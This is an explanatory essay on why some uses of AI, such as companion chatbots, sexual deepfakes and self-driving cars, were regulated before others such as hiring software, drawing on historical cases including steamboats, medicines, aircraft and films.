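# Which Uses of AI Are Regulated First, and Why

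## What counts as the first regulation of a technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the set of laws and official rules that limit how people build, sell and use software that does work once left to human judgement. Governments usually regulate one use of a new technology first and leave other uses alone for years, sometimes decades. In the United States, the states have written most of the rules on AI because Congress has passed little legislation on it. Kohler's *Technology Federalism* (2025) calls the states "regulators of first resort".

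States passed laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, much faster than laws on hiring software, even though employers were screening job applicants with software well before these chatbots had a mass audience. Employment also looked like a natural place for lawmakers to begin, according to MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026), because screening software can discriminate unintentionally. Lawmakers introduced many hiring bills but passed very few. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by 1 September 2026, and in ten of them the duties are heavier when the user is a minor.

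The chatbot laws have also become stricter than the hiring laws. In October 2026 New York banned a dozen kinds of "unsafe" chatbot behaviour toward under-18s. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that a developer who breaks the law could have to pay damages, shut the chatbot down and destroy data. Meanwhile, Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes states backing off from bias audits of hiring tools, which check whether a tool scores one group of applicants lower than another, and requiring only that applicants be notified.

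This contrast is easy to overstate. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) covers four workplace laws signed on one day in September 2026. One of them bars employers from dismissing or disciplining anyone solely on the output of an automated system. How far ahead chatbot regulation is depends on what one counts as regulation.

### Rules, domains, triggers and lags

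A *binding rule* is a law, regulation or licence condition that someone can enforce with a penalty, a lawsuit or a ban. Guidance and voluntary pledges do not count. For example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer lending, issued a circular in 2022 on what lenders must tell people who are denied credit by a complex algorithm, and another in 2024 on algorithmic scores in hiring. It withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice that described guidance as "generally non-binding" (Federal Register, 2025). The 2022 circular interpreted older law and lasted three years, so it is a poor starting point for a history of AI regulation.

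A *domain* is one kind of use of a technology, with its own users and victims, such as hiring software or companion chatbots. The number of states that regulate a domain depends on how broadly it is defined. Tobey and colleagues found twelve states with companion-chatbot laws, while an August table in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists fifteen states with chatbot laws. The extra three are Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, whose laws cover other kinds of chatbots.

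A *trigger* is the event or pressure without which lawmakers would not have adopted a rule when they did. The *lag* is the time from a technology's first wide use in a domain to the first binding rule for that domain. The end of the lag is much easier to date than its start. If companion chatbots came into wide use soon after ChatGPT's launch in 2022, the lag to the first state laws in 2025 was about three years. Smaller companion apps existed earlier, and the lag is longer if counted from them. Screening software spread so gradually that its lag can only be estimated roughly.

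### Three ways a rule arrives

The first regulation of a technology can be a new statute that a legislature passes for the domain. It can also come from an *existing regulator*, meaning a body that had legal authority over the activity before the technology entered it, when that body applies its old powers. Or a court or enforcement agency can settle the matter in a particular case, under a general law not written with the technology in mind.

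In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the legal scholar Kaminski points out that the law can respond to a danger with anything from a precautionary ban to a class action. Most AI laws use risk regulation, which imposes duties such as impact assessments and audits before any harm occurs. Kaminski argues that this approach usually assumes people will adopt the technology and seldom compensates anyone the technology injures. Lawsuits can compensate injured people, but only after the harm has occurred.

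Filing a lawsuit also does not create a rule. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, claiming that its chatbot had harmed children and deceived adults in breach of their consumer protection laws. The binding rules in that case are the old consumer laws, and only a judgment or settlement will show how far they apply to chatbots. In *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts traced lawsuits that use old wiretap statutes against chatbots and found 2 in 2021 and 30 in 2025. The earliest were under way four years before any state passed a chatbot law.

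Suppose a bank uses a computer to decide whether to lend someone money. The three routes can give very different answers about when American law first regulated that.

If regulators' actions count, the first regulation came in 1977. Congress had passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in March 1976 it extended the act to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance. Age was difficult to include because a lender may have sound statistical reasons to consider it. A memo on the bill, held by the Ford Presidential Library (1976), describes a compromise that let lenders consider age only through an "empirically based, statistically sound" scoring system that did not lower applicants' scores for being old.

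The Federal Reserve then had to define such a system. Its draft, in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B* (1976), describes a method that gives points for an applicant's answers to key questions, weights the points by the lender's past experience with applicants, and produces a number that predicts whether the applicant will be willing and able to repay. The lender had to use accepted sampling methods, and the score had to bear a statistically significant relation to credit risk. An applicant aged 65 had to receive at least as many points for age as the best-scoring age group. This is, in effect, a legal standard for a predictive model fitted to past data. The amended act took effect in March 1977, and Federal Reserve testimony (2010) still described the standard in nearly the same words.

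If only statutes about AI count, the first regulation dates from May 2024, when Colorado became the first state to impose a duty of care on developers and deployers of *high-risk systems*. These are AI systems that a law subjects to strict duties because they affect matters such as jobs, credit or schooling. Even this date is debatable, since Kohler notes that nineteen states had adopted broad consumer privacy laws since 2018, and that most of these regulate automated decisions in areas such as finance without being labeled AI laws.

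If enforcement cases count, July 2025 is a good candidate. That month, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the lender Earnest had never tested its AI underwriting models for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking criterion harms one group more than others. One input was the average default rate at the applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The office relied on existing consumer protection and fair lending laws. There may well be earlier cases, so this one shows only that regulators could take this route by 2025.

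The first regulation can defensibly be dated to 1977, 2024 or 2025. Using 1977 makes the lag for modern AI lending negative, because the rule predates the models. It makes sense to date each route separately and specify which one a claim of "first" refers to.

The first regulation of a technology may also not last. Regulation B contained an "effects test", which allowed challenges to a lending practice based on its results, whatever the lender intended. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) dates the test's first publication to 1977, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) dates its removal to 21 July 2026.

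### Bills, laws and laws in force

News coverage tends to measure regulation by counting bills, but legislators can introduce a bill with little effort. State lawmakers introduced 86 bills on private-sector AI in 2023 and 589 in 2025, according to National Conference of State Legislatures estimates cited in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). By November 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. In August, when the tracker listed 98, Gluck and Fryc found only eleven that governors had signed that year. Arizona's governor vetoed a bill to protect children from chatbots after both chambers had passed it (Public Citizen, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*).

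A signed law may not bind anyone for some time. Of the twelve companion-chatbot laws that Tobey and colleagues analysed, three were in effect at the start of September 2026 and nine were due to start in 2027. Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI systems never took effect. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), the state repealed it in May 2026 and replaced it with a more limited law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

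Other jurisdictions may not follow the first one to act. A 2021 New York City law was the first to require bias audits of hiring software, which must be independent and done every year. MultiState found low compliance, and no other jurisdiction has copied the model. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that a December 2025 state audit found significant gaps in the city's enforcement. By contrast, New York State's first chatbot law came in 2025, and eleven other states had one by the following September.

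Whether hiring software or chatbots came first depends on the measure. Hiring software had a binding rule by 2019, when Illinois passed a law on employers' use of AI to analyse video interviews, while the first chatbot statutes came in 2025. By laws in force at the start of September 2026, the two were about level, with three states regulating chatbots and at least New York City, Illinois and California regulating hiring software. Chatbots lead in the number of states that have enacted laws and in how strict those laws are. LexisNexis' *AI's Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators* names California, Colorado, Illinois and Texas among the states with laws on AI in employment decisions, and Connecticut joined them in 2026, but that is still well short of the twelve states that have enacted chatbot laws. The question is therefore why chatbot rules spread so fast and became so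 strict.

### Two errors of inference

The famous cases in which a law followed a disaster can't show on their own what triggers regulation, because they leave out disasters that led to no law and laws that followed no disaster. Suppose that, of forty hypothetical uses of AI, twenty have a widely reported disaster and twenty don't, and that legislatures regulate five uses in each group within five years. A writer who collects only the disasters that led to laws will find five examples and conclude that disasters drive regulation. But legislatures regulate one in four uses in both groups, so the disasters make no difference.

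Gluck and Fryc note that chatbot bills often respond to high-profile incidents. Those incidents were national news, so they may help explain why lawmakers in 37 states introduced bills, but they cannot by themselves explain why Georgia enacted a law while Arizona's bill was vetoed.

The other error is to assume that whatever happened just before a law caused it. The eight states' lawsuit against OpenAI came too late to influence New York legislators' votes on the ban on unsafe chatbot features. The governor signed the ban on 28 October 2026, only weeks after the states sued, but Gluck and Fryc's table had already listed New York's outstanding chatbot bills in August as passed by the legislature and waiting for the governor. At most, the lawsuit affected the governor's decision to sign, which also came in the middle of a re-election campaign. Similarly, California's governor vetoed an earlier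 version of the state's law on automated dismissals in 2025, so the idea for that law predates the events of 2026.

A late event can still be a trigger in the sense defined above if the bill would otherwise have died in committee. Determining this requires knowing when a legislator introduced the bill, where it stood the day before the event, and whether the text or the votes changed afterwards. Press accounts of a signing ceremony rarely include these details.

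### Four explanations of the order

Four explanations of the order compete, and each predicts a different one.

The first explanation is that rules follow accidents with visible victims, especially what the political scientist Thomas Birkland calls focusing events, which are sudden, harmful and widely reported events that push a problem up the political agenda. If so, uses of AI that kill or injure identifiable people should be regulated first, and uses whose harm is spread across many people and shows up mainly in statistics, such as biased screening, should be regulated late.

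On the second account, rules come soonest where an existing regulator or an occupational licensing requirement already covers the activity. Such a requirement makes it illegal to do a job, such as therapy or driving, without a state permit. Lending, medicine, therapy and driving should therefore be regulated before general-purpose chatbots.

Under the third explanation, lawmakers act first to protect people they see as unable to protect themselves, so we would expect them to regulate uses that endanger children before uses that affect working adults.

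The fourth explanation is that rules come first where an organised group stands to gain from them and the opposition is weak or divided. If so, AI uses that threaten unions, licensed professions or performers would be regulated early, and those whose victims are not organised would be regulated last.

Companion chatbots are a poor test of these explanations, though they are the most striking case. A child harmed by a chatbot is both a visible victim and a member of a vulnerable group, so an early chatbot law fits two of the explanations equally well.

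## What brought the first rules for steamboats, medicines, aircraft and other technologies

The four explanations are easier to tell apart with older technologies than with chatbots. Steamboat explosions killed both adults and children, while child labour in cotton mills harmed children without any single disaster. Some inventions entered a field that officials already oversaw, and others had no obvious regulator. Because governments regulated all nine technologies below, these cases can show what lawmakers regulated first and how long it took, but not how often a harm leads to no law.

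The starting dates are rough, so the difference between lags of nine and twelve years means little, though the difference between two and fifty-eight is meaningful. Some technologies have two rows because lawmakers addressed two of their harms at very different times.

| Technology and start of wide use | First binding rule, and lag | Harm named | Victims | Who already had authority | Who asked and who objected |
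|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile mills, Britain, 1771 | Act of 1802; 31 years | Fever, night work, long hours | Pauper apprentices | Magistrates and parish officers | Doctors and one large mill owner asked; other owners objected |
| Steamboats, US, 1807 | Federal Act of 1838; 31 years (Alabama, 1826; 19 years) | Boiler explosions | Passengers and crew | Customs collectors | Petitioners and two presidents asked; boat owners objected |
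| Antitoxins and vaccines, US, about 1895 | Act of 1902; 7 years | Contamination with tetanus | Children | City health departments | Doctors, officials and larger makers asked; little opposition |
| Packaged medicines, US, early 1800s | Act of 1906; many decades | False labels, hidden alcohol and narcotics | Buyers in general | State chemists | Federal chemists, doctors and women's clubs asked; medicine makers objected |
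| Ship radio, US, about 1901 | Act of 1910; 9 years | Ships unable to call for help | Passengers and crew | Customs collectors | Members of Congress asked after a rescue; the Navy asked for the 1912 rules and amateurs objected |
| Films, Chicago, 1905 | Ordinance of 1907; 2 years | Crime and indecency on screen | Children | Police | Reformers and a newspaper asked; exhibitors objected |
| Films, Britain, 1896 | Act of 1909; 13 years | Fire | Audiences | Councils that licensed music halls | London's council asked |
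| Cars on the road, US, late 1890s | Connecticut speed law, 1901; about 3 years | Speed | Other road users | Towns that limited the speed of horses | Other road users asked; motorists wanted higher limits |
| Design of cars, US, about 1908 | National Act of 1966; 58 years | Injury in crashes | Drivers and passengers | State motor vehicle offices | Safety campaigners and senators asked; carmakers resisted |
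| Aircraft, US, 1914 | Federal Act of 1926; 12 years (Connecticut, 1911, came earlier than the first airline) | Crashes | Pilots, passengers, people below | A few states | Aircraft makers and operators asked; some in Congress defended state powers |
| Gene splicing, US, 1973 | Research funding conditions, 1976; 3 years (Cambridge ordinance, 1977; 4 years) | Escape of an altered microbe | None known | The National Institutes of Health, as funder | Scientists asked; other scientists objected |
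| Internet content, US, about 1994 | Decency law, 1996; 2 years | Indecent material | Children | Prosecutors, under obscenity law | A senator and religious groups asked; civil liberties groups objected |
| Children's data online, US, about 1994 | Privacy law, 1998; 4 years | Collection of personal details | Children under 13 | The Federal Trade Commission | The Commission and children's media groups asked; little opposition |

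### Steamboats

Robert Fulton began commercial steamboat service on the Hudson in 1807, and in 1811 his company sent a boat down the Mississippi. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) dates the first recorded explosion on the western rivers to June 1816, when a clogged safety valve burst a boiler on the *Washington*. Congress first took up the problem in 1824, after the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour and killed thirteen people. A House committee reported a bill, but it did not pass because Congress was occupied with other business, according to *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008).

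States regulated steamboat safety before the federal government did. Alabama passed a law in 1826, Louisiana in 1834 and Kentucky in 1837. Mashaw judges these laws ineffective. Some had little substance, and most of the traffic ran between states, where federal courts would not let a state's safety rules apply to a boat once it left that state.

In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing about sixty people (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, 1994). The House responded by asking for information. The Treasury gave money to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, in what historians regard as the first federal research grant. Its team spent five years on experiments, blowing up test boilers in a quarry, and disproved the common belief that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded.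 Meanwhile, in 1832, a House committee drafted a bill to require licences and regular pressure tests, but the committee itself doubted that such rules would work, and the bill did not pass. President Jackson asked Congress for a law in 1833, again without result.

The Senate had worked for months on the first federal steamboat law, and had passed a bill, before the *Moselle* exploded just off Cincinnati on 25 April 1838. Brockmann's *Introduction* describes a seven-page draft dated 9 January. Popular accounts usually credit the law to the explosion, which killed 151 people according to Langlois and colleagues, or 81 according to White. The House acted only after the explosion, and the bill became law on 7 July. The disaster therefore cannot explain why the bill existed or most of what it contained, but it may well explain why the House passed it, since the 1824 and 1832 bills had both failed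 there.

Congress tied the new rule to a permission that owners already needed. A 1793 law required vessels in the coastal trade to enrol with customs officers, and from 1838 a steamboat owner also had to show the customs collector a certificate of inspection. District judges chose the inspectors, who charged the owner five dollars for the hull and five for the boilers. The statute set no test for a sound boiler, so captains could look for a lenient inspector. Congress made negligent steamboat officers liable to prosecution for manslaughter, but Mashaw reports only eighteen federal prosecutions in the first decade. The law also required crews to open the safety valves whenever the boat stopped, which the Commissioner of Patents later found could set off an explosion.

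Pressure for a better law began almost at once. A report that the U.S. Congress printed in 1840 counted 272 known accidents, 207 of them on the western rivers, and described petitions that had been arriving for years. The report's committee had already recommended many of the technical provisions that became law in 1852. Cincinnati engineers asked for training and licences in 1844. Members of the House tried to change the law with *A Bill To amend an act* in January 1844 and *H. R. 254* in February 1848.

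On 28 July 1852 the steamboat *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson. MaritimeQuest's *Daily Event for July 28, 2008* (2008) describes the trip as a race against a rival boat. At least seventy people died, including a former mayor of New York. The House passed a new steamboat bill by 147 votes to 27 on 25 August, according to Voteview's *32nd Congress > House > Vote 303*. The bill became law on 30 August, 33 days after the fire.

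The contents of the Steamboat Act of 1852 suggest that it was not a panicked response to the burning of the *Henry Clay*, though the dates suggest it was. The act's forty-four sections specify iron plate, pump sizes and maximum boiler pressure, set up nine supervised districts, and replace inspectors paid a five-dollar fee with salaried ones. Most of this concerns explosions, which had been frequent. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts seven in the eight months before the act, with more than seven hundred dead. The fire in late July could have hurried the final vote and perhaps strengthened the fire precautions, but it is very unlikely to have produced the rest. The House roll call doesn't show how far the Senate had got by 28 July, so it can't settle whether the fire rescued a stalled bill or only sped up a moving one.

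Part of the industry also wanted the 1852 law. Langlois and colleagues found that eastern shipowners tended to oppose it, while western owners wanted the government to take over the inspection system. Owners also pressed for engineers to be licensed, and in a kind of exchange they got rid of an 1838 clause that treated any explosion as evidence of negligence.

The same study found that steamboat travel was becoming safer per mile, which is evidence against the idea that Congress stepped in because the boats were becoming more dangerous. Deaths from explosions averaged about 0.29 per million person-miles a year in 1825–34 and about 0.09 in 1842–51. Disasters continued because traffic grew from about 31 million person-miles in 1825 to 1,240 million in 1851. The 1838 Act had no detectable effect on the rate, but the 1852 Act did. In 1853 there were 0.0022 explosions per million person-miles,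 compared with 0.0095 projected from the earlier trend. These figures come from a first draft and a short data series, but they show a clear, long decline before regulation.

The worst disaster came thirteen years later, in April 1865, when a badly patched boiler exploded on the *Sultana*. She had left Memphis with about two thousand freed Union prisoners aboard, though inspectors had certified her for fewer than four hundred people. Well over a thousand died. White thinks the existing law would probably have prevented the disaster if officials had enforced it. *Steamboat-Inspection Service* (Short, 1922) records that Congress did not create a central office for the inspectors until 1871, six years after the explosion.

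### Medicines

Federal drug law began in 1848, when customs examiners started checking imported drugs for adulteration, but no federal official checked what American firms made. Diphtheria antitoxin, made from the blood of immunised horses, came into wide American use around 1895. In the autumn of 1901, thirteen children in St Louis died of tetanus after doctors gave them antitoxin that the city's health department had made from an infected horse. Nine children in Camden, New Jersey, died of tetanus that year after smallpox vaccination.

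Doctors and officials in the District of Columbia drafted a bill, and the larger manufacturers, which had the most to lose from a second scandal, supported it. The victims were children and the cause was clear, and Congress passed the bill in July 1902 with little debate. The law required anyone selling vaccines or antitoxins across state lines to have a federal licence and admit inspectors. Of the cases in the table, this one comes closest to the popular picture, in which lawmakers respond to a disaster by writing a bill and passing it within a year.

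The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act had a much longer history, with food and drug bills introduced in Congress since 1879. Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, campaigned for a law for years, with help from women's clubs and, later, the American Medical Association. The makers of packaged remedies opposed it, because many of their products contained alcohol, opium or cocaine that the label did not mention. The Senate passed its bill on 21 February 1906, days before the book publication of *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the Chicago meat trade, which often gets the credit for the act. A socialist newspaper had already serialised the novel. The outcry may have helped in the House, which had failed to act on earlier bills.

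In 1937, American drug law mostly dealt with labels and did not require a firm to test a medicine before selling it. That year the Massengill company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and the firm had checked the flavour but not the toxicity. The product killed more than a hundred people, many of them children. Inspectors could seize it mainly because the word "Elixir" in its name implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none, so it was mislabelled.

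In 1933, Senator Royal Copeland introduced the first version of a bill to replace the 1906 drug law. The Senate passed a later version in March 1937, six months before the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide. The deaths led Congress to add a requirement that manufacturers show a new drug to be safe before putting it on the market, and the president signed the act in June 1938. Without the deaths, there might still have been a new drug law around that time, but it probably would not have included that requirement.

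The 1962 drug amendments began with hearings on drug prices and passed after a disaster that happened mostly abroad. Senator Estes Kefauver opened the hearings in 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961, but by June 1962 his colleagues had stripped out much of it. In July the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies abroad. Few American babies were harmed because she had kept it off the market, though the company had already sent samples to doctors. Congress then revived the bill, and it became law in October.

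The central provision of the 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments, passed after the thalidomide disaster, required makers to prove that a drug works. Thalidomide's problem was safety, which American law had covered since 1938. Kefauver had started with drug prices and patents, but his provisions on them were dropped before the law passed. A disaster can therefore lead to a law that would not have prevented it, and the drafters of a stalled bill may benefit most from public alarm.

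### Aircraft

No catastrophe prompted the first aviation rules. In 1911 the British Parliament gave the Home Secretary power to ban flying over chosen areas, shortly before a coronation that would fill London with crowds. That same year, Connecticut required owners to register aircraft and pilots to hold licences. The aviation industry barely existed then, and the first scheduled airline, between St Petersburg and Tampa in Florida, did not open until 1 January 1914.

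Federal rules for aviation did not come until 1926, and the industry itself asked for them. After the First World War anyone could buy a cheap surplus aeroplane and sell rides, and established companies found that crashes frightened off passengers, investors and insurers. State rules also differed, which was a problem for aircraft that could cross state lines in an hour. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, supported the companies and remarked that it was strange for an industry to seek its own regulation. The Senate passed an aviation bill in 1922, but the House did not, partly because members disagreed over how far federal power extended to flights within a single state.

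In September 1925 the Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm over Ohio, killing fourteen of its crew. Colonel Billy Mitchell publicly accused his superiors of negligence, and President Coolidge appointed a board to study aviation as a whole. The board recommended federal regulation of civil flying, the Senate passed a new bill in December, and Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. The act allowed the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft and set traffic rules.

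A military airship crash led to a law on commercial aeroplanes because it brought aviation to the president's attention when a bill was already pending and the industry was willing to be regulated. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) attributes the detail and safety record of aviation regulation to the many accidents since 1914. That explanation fits the later rules much better than the first ones. For example, after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956 and killed 128 people, Congress set up a new federal aviation agency within about two years.

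### Textile mills, ship radio and films

Cotton mills are the oldest case. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered mill at Cromford in 1771, and parishes soon began apprenticing pauper children to mill owners. In 1784 a fever broke out at a mill near Manchester. Local doctors blamed overcrowding, bad air and night work, and the magistrates resolved to stop sending apprentices to mills that worked them at night. The magistrates already had authority over these children, and they acted eighteen years before Parliament did.

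Sir Robert Peel, whose family ran that mill, introduced the 1802 Act. It limited apprentices to twelve hours' work a day, phased out night work and required some schooling. It left out children who lived with their parents, because the law treated apprentices as wards of the parish and other children as their parents' concern. Local visitors, usually a magistrate and a clergyman, enforced it badly. Parliament covered other children in cotton mills in 1819, and in 1833 it created professional factory inspectors and banned most textile mills from employing children under nine. The evidence behind the 1833 Act was testimony about exhaustion, beatings and deformed limbs, rather than a single disaster like the *Moselle* explosion.

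Ship radio is unusual because a successful use of it led to regulation. In January 1909 two liners, the *Republic* and the *Florida*, collided in fog off Nantucket. The *Republic*'s operator radioed for help, and another ship took off more than 1,500 people; six died. The danger was the lack of a radio, so in June 1910 Congress passed a law requiring large passenger ships to carry one, along with a trained operator.

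The Radio Act of August 1912 followed the sinking of the *Titanic* that April, but much of it had other origins. The Navy had complained for years that amateurs were drowning out its signals, and earlier that April the Senate had agreed to a 1906 international radio convention that the United States then had to carry out. The sinking's influence is clearer in a separate law of July 1912. The operator on a nearby ship had gone to bed before the *Titanic*'s distress calls began, and the July law required ships to keep a radio watch day and night.

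Storefront cinemas that charged five cents spread across American cities from 1905, and by 1907 Chicago had more than a hundred. The *Chicago Tribune* and social reformers complained that the cinemas taught children crime and indecency. In November 1907, only about two years after the cinemas began to spread, the city required a police permit for every film. Nobody had to prove that any child had been harmed.

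British lawmakers justified the Cinematograph Act of 1909 as a fire safety measure. Early film stock was celluloid, which burns fiercely, and in 1897 a projector lamp had started a fire at a Paris charity bazaar that killed 126 people. London's council licensed music halls but had no power over shops that showed films without music. The Act required a council licence for any place showing celluloid film to the public. Councils soon attached conditions about Sunday opening and which films a cinema could show, so a fire law became the legal basis for film censorship in Britain.

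### Cars, gene splicing and the internet

American lawmakers regulated drivers decades before they regulated how well cars protected the people inside. Towns already limited the speed of horses, so a speed limit for motorists was a small step. Connecticut set one in 1901, at 12 miles an hour in cities and 15 in the country. States later required lamps, brakes and drivers' licences, but no national rule covered how a car should protect its occupants until 1966.

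Car safety rules were delayed despite many deaths. The National Safety Council announced the millionth American road death in December 1951, and Lupo puts the annual toll in 1966 at about 50,000. One reason for the delay was an older view, described by Lupo, that safety meant preventing collisions, which was the duty of road engineers and, above all, drivers. In the 1960s safety researchers argued that some crashes were inevitable and that manufacturers should design cars to protect people when crashes happened, which moved the responsibility to a handful of large companies.

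Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed carmakers for dangerous cars. General Motors hired detectives to look into Nader's private life, and its president apologised at a Senate hearing in March 1966. Once again, a bill already existed, because President Johnson had sent Congress a safety bill a few weeks before the hearing. Neither chamber recorded a vote against the version it first passed. As with steamboats, the risk was already falling, from 0.18 deaths per million vehicle-miles in the mid-1920s to 0.055 in 1967, according to Langlois and colleagues.

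Scientists called for precautions on gene splicing before it had caused any harm. Biologists first moved genes between organisms in the laboratory in 1972 and 1973. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, one of the pioneers, asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments for fear that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions, and the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976.

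Whether those guidelines count as a binding rule is a close question. Asilomar was a voluntary pledge and does not count. The guidelines bound researchers funded by the agency, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its grant, but they did not cover private companies. The first ordinary law was a local ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed in February 1977, after halting some of the research in 1976. Congress considered several bills around then but passed none. Scientists who had called for caution argued that a statute would be too rigid. By 1978 no known injury had occurred, and the agency was relaxing its rules.

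This case does not prove that regulators can act on foresight alone, because it had unusual advantages. There were few laboratories, most of them depended on one funder, and the researchers themselves asked for restraint. There was also almost no commercial product to protect. The first drug made this way, human insulin, did not reach American patients until 1982.

Laws against hacking already covered the internet, but the first American laws aimed at the public web concerned children. Senator James Exon introduced a bill against online indecency in February 1995, and the Senate adopted a version in June by 84 to 16. *Time* magazine's cover story on "cyberporn", which relied on a study that critics soon discredited, appeared after that vote. The Communications Decency Act became law in February 1996. The Supreme Court struck down its indecency provisions in 1997 because they also restricted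 what adults could say to each other.

The 1998 Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires websites to get a parent's permission before collecting personal details from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, had examined a children's website in 1997 under its general power over deceptive practices. In June 1998 it asked Congress for a specific law, and Congress passed one in October. Adults got no comparable federal privacy law, even though websites collected their details too.

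### Which harms come first

The most common of these triggers is a single violent event that kills many people, and the same hazard can go unregulated far longer when it kills a few at a time. Steam boilers show this best, because factories and railways used them too. Mashaw notes that no boiler explosion in a factory or on a railway killed as many people at once as one on a crowded boat. Massachusetts began its statewide boiler code only in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people. Cars killed far more Americans than steamboats did, usually one or two at a time, and national design standards for cars took 58 years.

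Harm to children prompted first rules almost as often, and lawmakers seem to have needed less proof of it. Chicago censored films on suspicion, and Congress passed the decency law without a disaster. Both acted within about two years of wide use, faster than lawmakers did for any of the physical dangers in the table. But child apprentices in the cotton mills waited three decades for protection. That delay may have had more to do with the period than with the victims, since Britain in 1802 had no factory inspectors and few precedents for interfering in a private workplace.

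Disasters rarely started the push for regulation, though the antitoxin deaths of 1901 did and the *Republic* collision probably did. For the steamboat law of 1838, the aviation law of 1926, and the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, a bill or a long run of earlier bills already existed, and the event changed how quickly the law passed or how it was worded. The same is very likely true of the steamboat law of 1852.

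Slow, scattered harm to adults has rarely prompted the first rules for a technology. Buyers of mislabelled medicines were cheated and sometimes poisoned for most of a century before the US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. Lost livelihoods have prompted first rules even less often. Machines ruined many English textile workers in the same decades that Parliament was protecting apprentices. The workers petitioned for help, but Parliament repealed old laws that had restricted some of the machines, and in 1812 it made breaking stocking frames punishable by death.

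## Which AI uses American law regulated first

American lawmakers began with self-driving cars. In June 2011 Nevada told its Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules for them, when only engineers and test drivers were using them. As with Connecticut's aircraft law a century earlier, a state acted before there was much of an industry. Lawmakers did little about other uses of AI for the next eight years. Then, between March and August 2019, Virginia adopted binding rules on sexual deepfakes, San Francisco on police face recognition, Texas on election deepfakes and Illinois on AI-scored job interviews. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, video or recording of a real person, and a sexual deepfake shows someone in sexual content without their consent.

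The table dates each rule by its adoption, and its lags and counts of states are rough.

| Domain | First binding rule | Lag | When about ten states had a law | Federal statute on this use | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles | Nevada, 2011 | None; only test cars existed | About 2017 | None by the end of 2025 | State permission to test or operate; at first, a special endorsement on the driver's licence |
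| Police face recognition | San Francisco, 2019 (Oregon, 2015, for body-camera footage only) | Ten years or more | About 2022 | None | Bans on some or all police use; several later laws require a court order or a serious crime |
| Election deepfakes | Texas, 2019 | 1 to 2 years | 2024 | None | No deceptive video of a candidate shortly before a vote; many later laws accept a label |
| Sexual deepfakes | Virginia, 2019 | Under 2 years | 2023 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | No sharing without consent; platforms must remove images on request |
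| Hiring software | Illinois, 2019; New York City, 2021 | Hard to date; probably ten years or more | Not reached; about seven in 2026 | None | Notice to applicants; a yearly bias audit in New York City |
| Insurance and health claims | Colorado, 2021 (insurance); California, 2024 (health claims) | Hard to date | Nearly reached in 2026 | None | No unfair discrimination by algorithm; a qualified person must decide on denials |
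| Therapy chatbots | Utah, 2025 | About 8 years from the first popular apps | Not reached; at least six in 2026 | None | Disclosure and privacy duties in Utah; bans on AI therapy elsewhere |
| Companion chatbots | New York, 2025; California, 2025 (first duties toward minors) | About 3 years from ChatGPT | 2026 | None | Disclosure and a suicide protocol; since 2026, limits on design |
| Frontier models | California, 2025 | 2 to 3 years | Not reached; three in 2026 | None; a draft bill in June 2026 | A published safety plan and incident reports; outside audits in Illinois |
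| Pricing algorithms | San Francisco, 2024 (rents); New York State, 2025 (consumer prices) | Ten years or more | Not reached by the end of 2025 | None | No rent-setting software that pools landlords' private data; notice when personal data set a price |

The date of a domain's first rule is a poor guide to how fast its rules spread. The first rules on sexual deepfakes and on hiring software date from the same year. Ten states had a sexual-deepfake law by 2023, but fewer than ten have a law on hiring software seven years after the first rule.

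San Francisco's ordinance barred the police and every other city department from using face recognition, but it did not restrict shops or landlords. The city's 2024 rule on rents does cover private business, barring landlords from using software that combines competitors' confidential data to recommend a rent.

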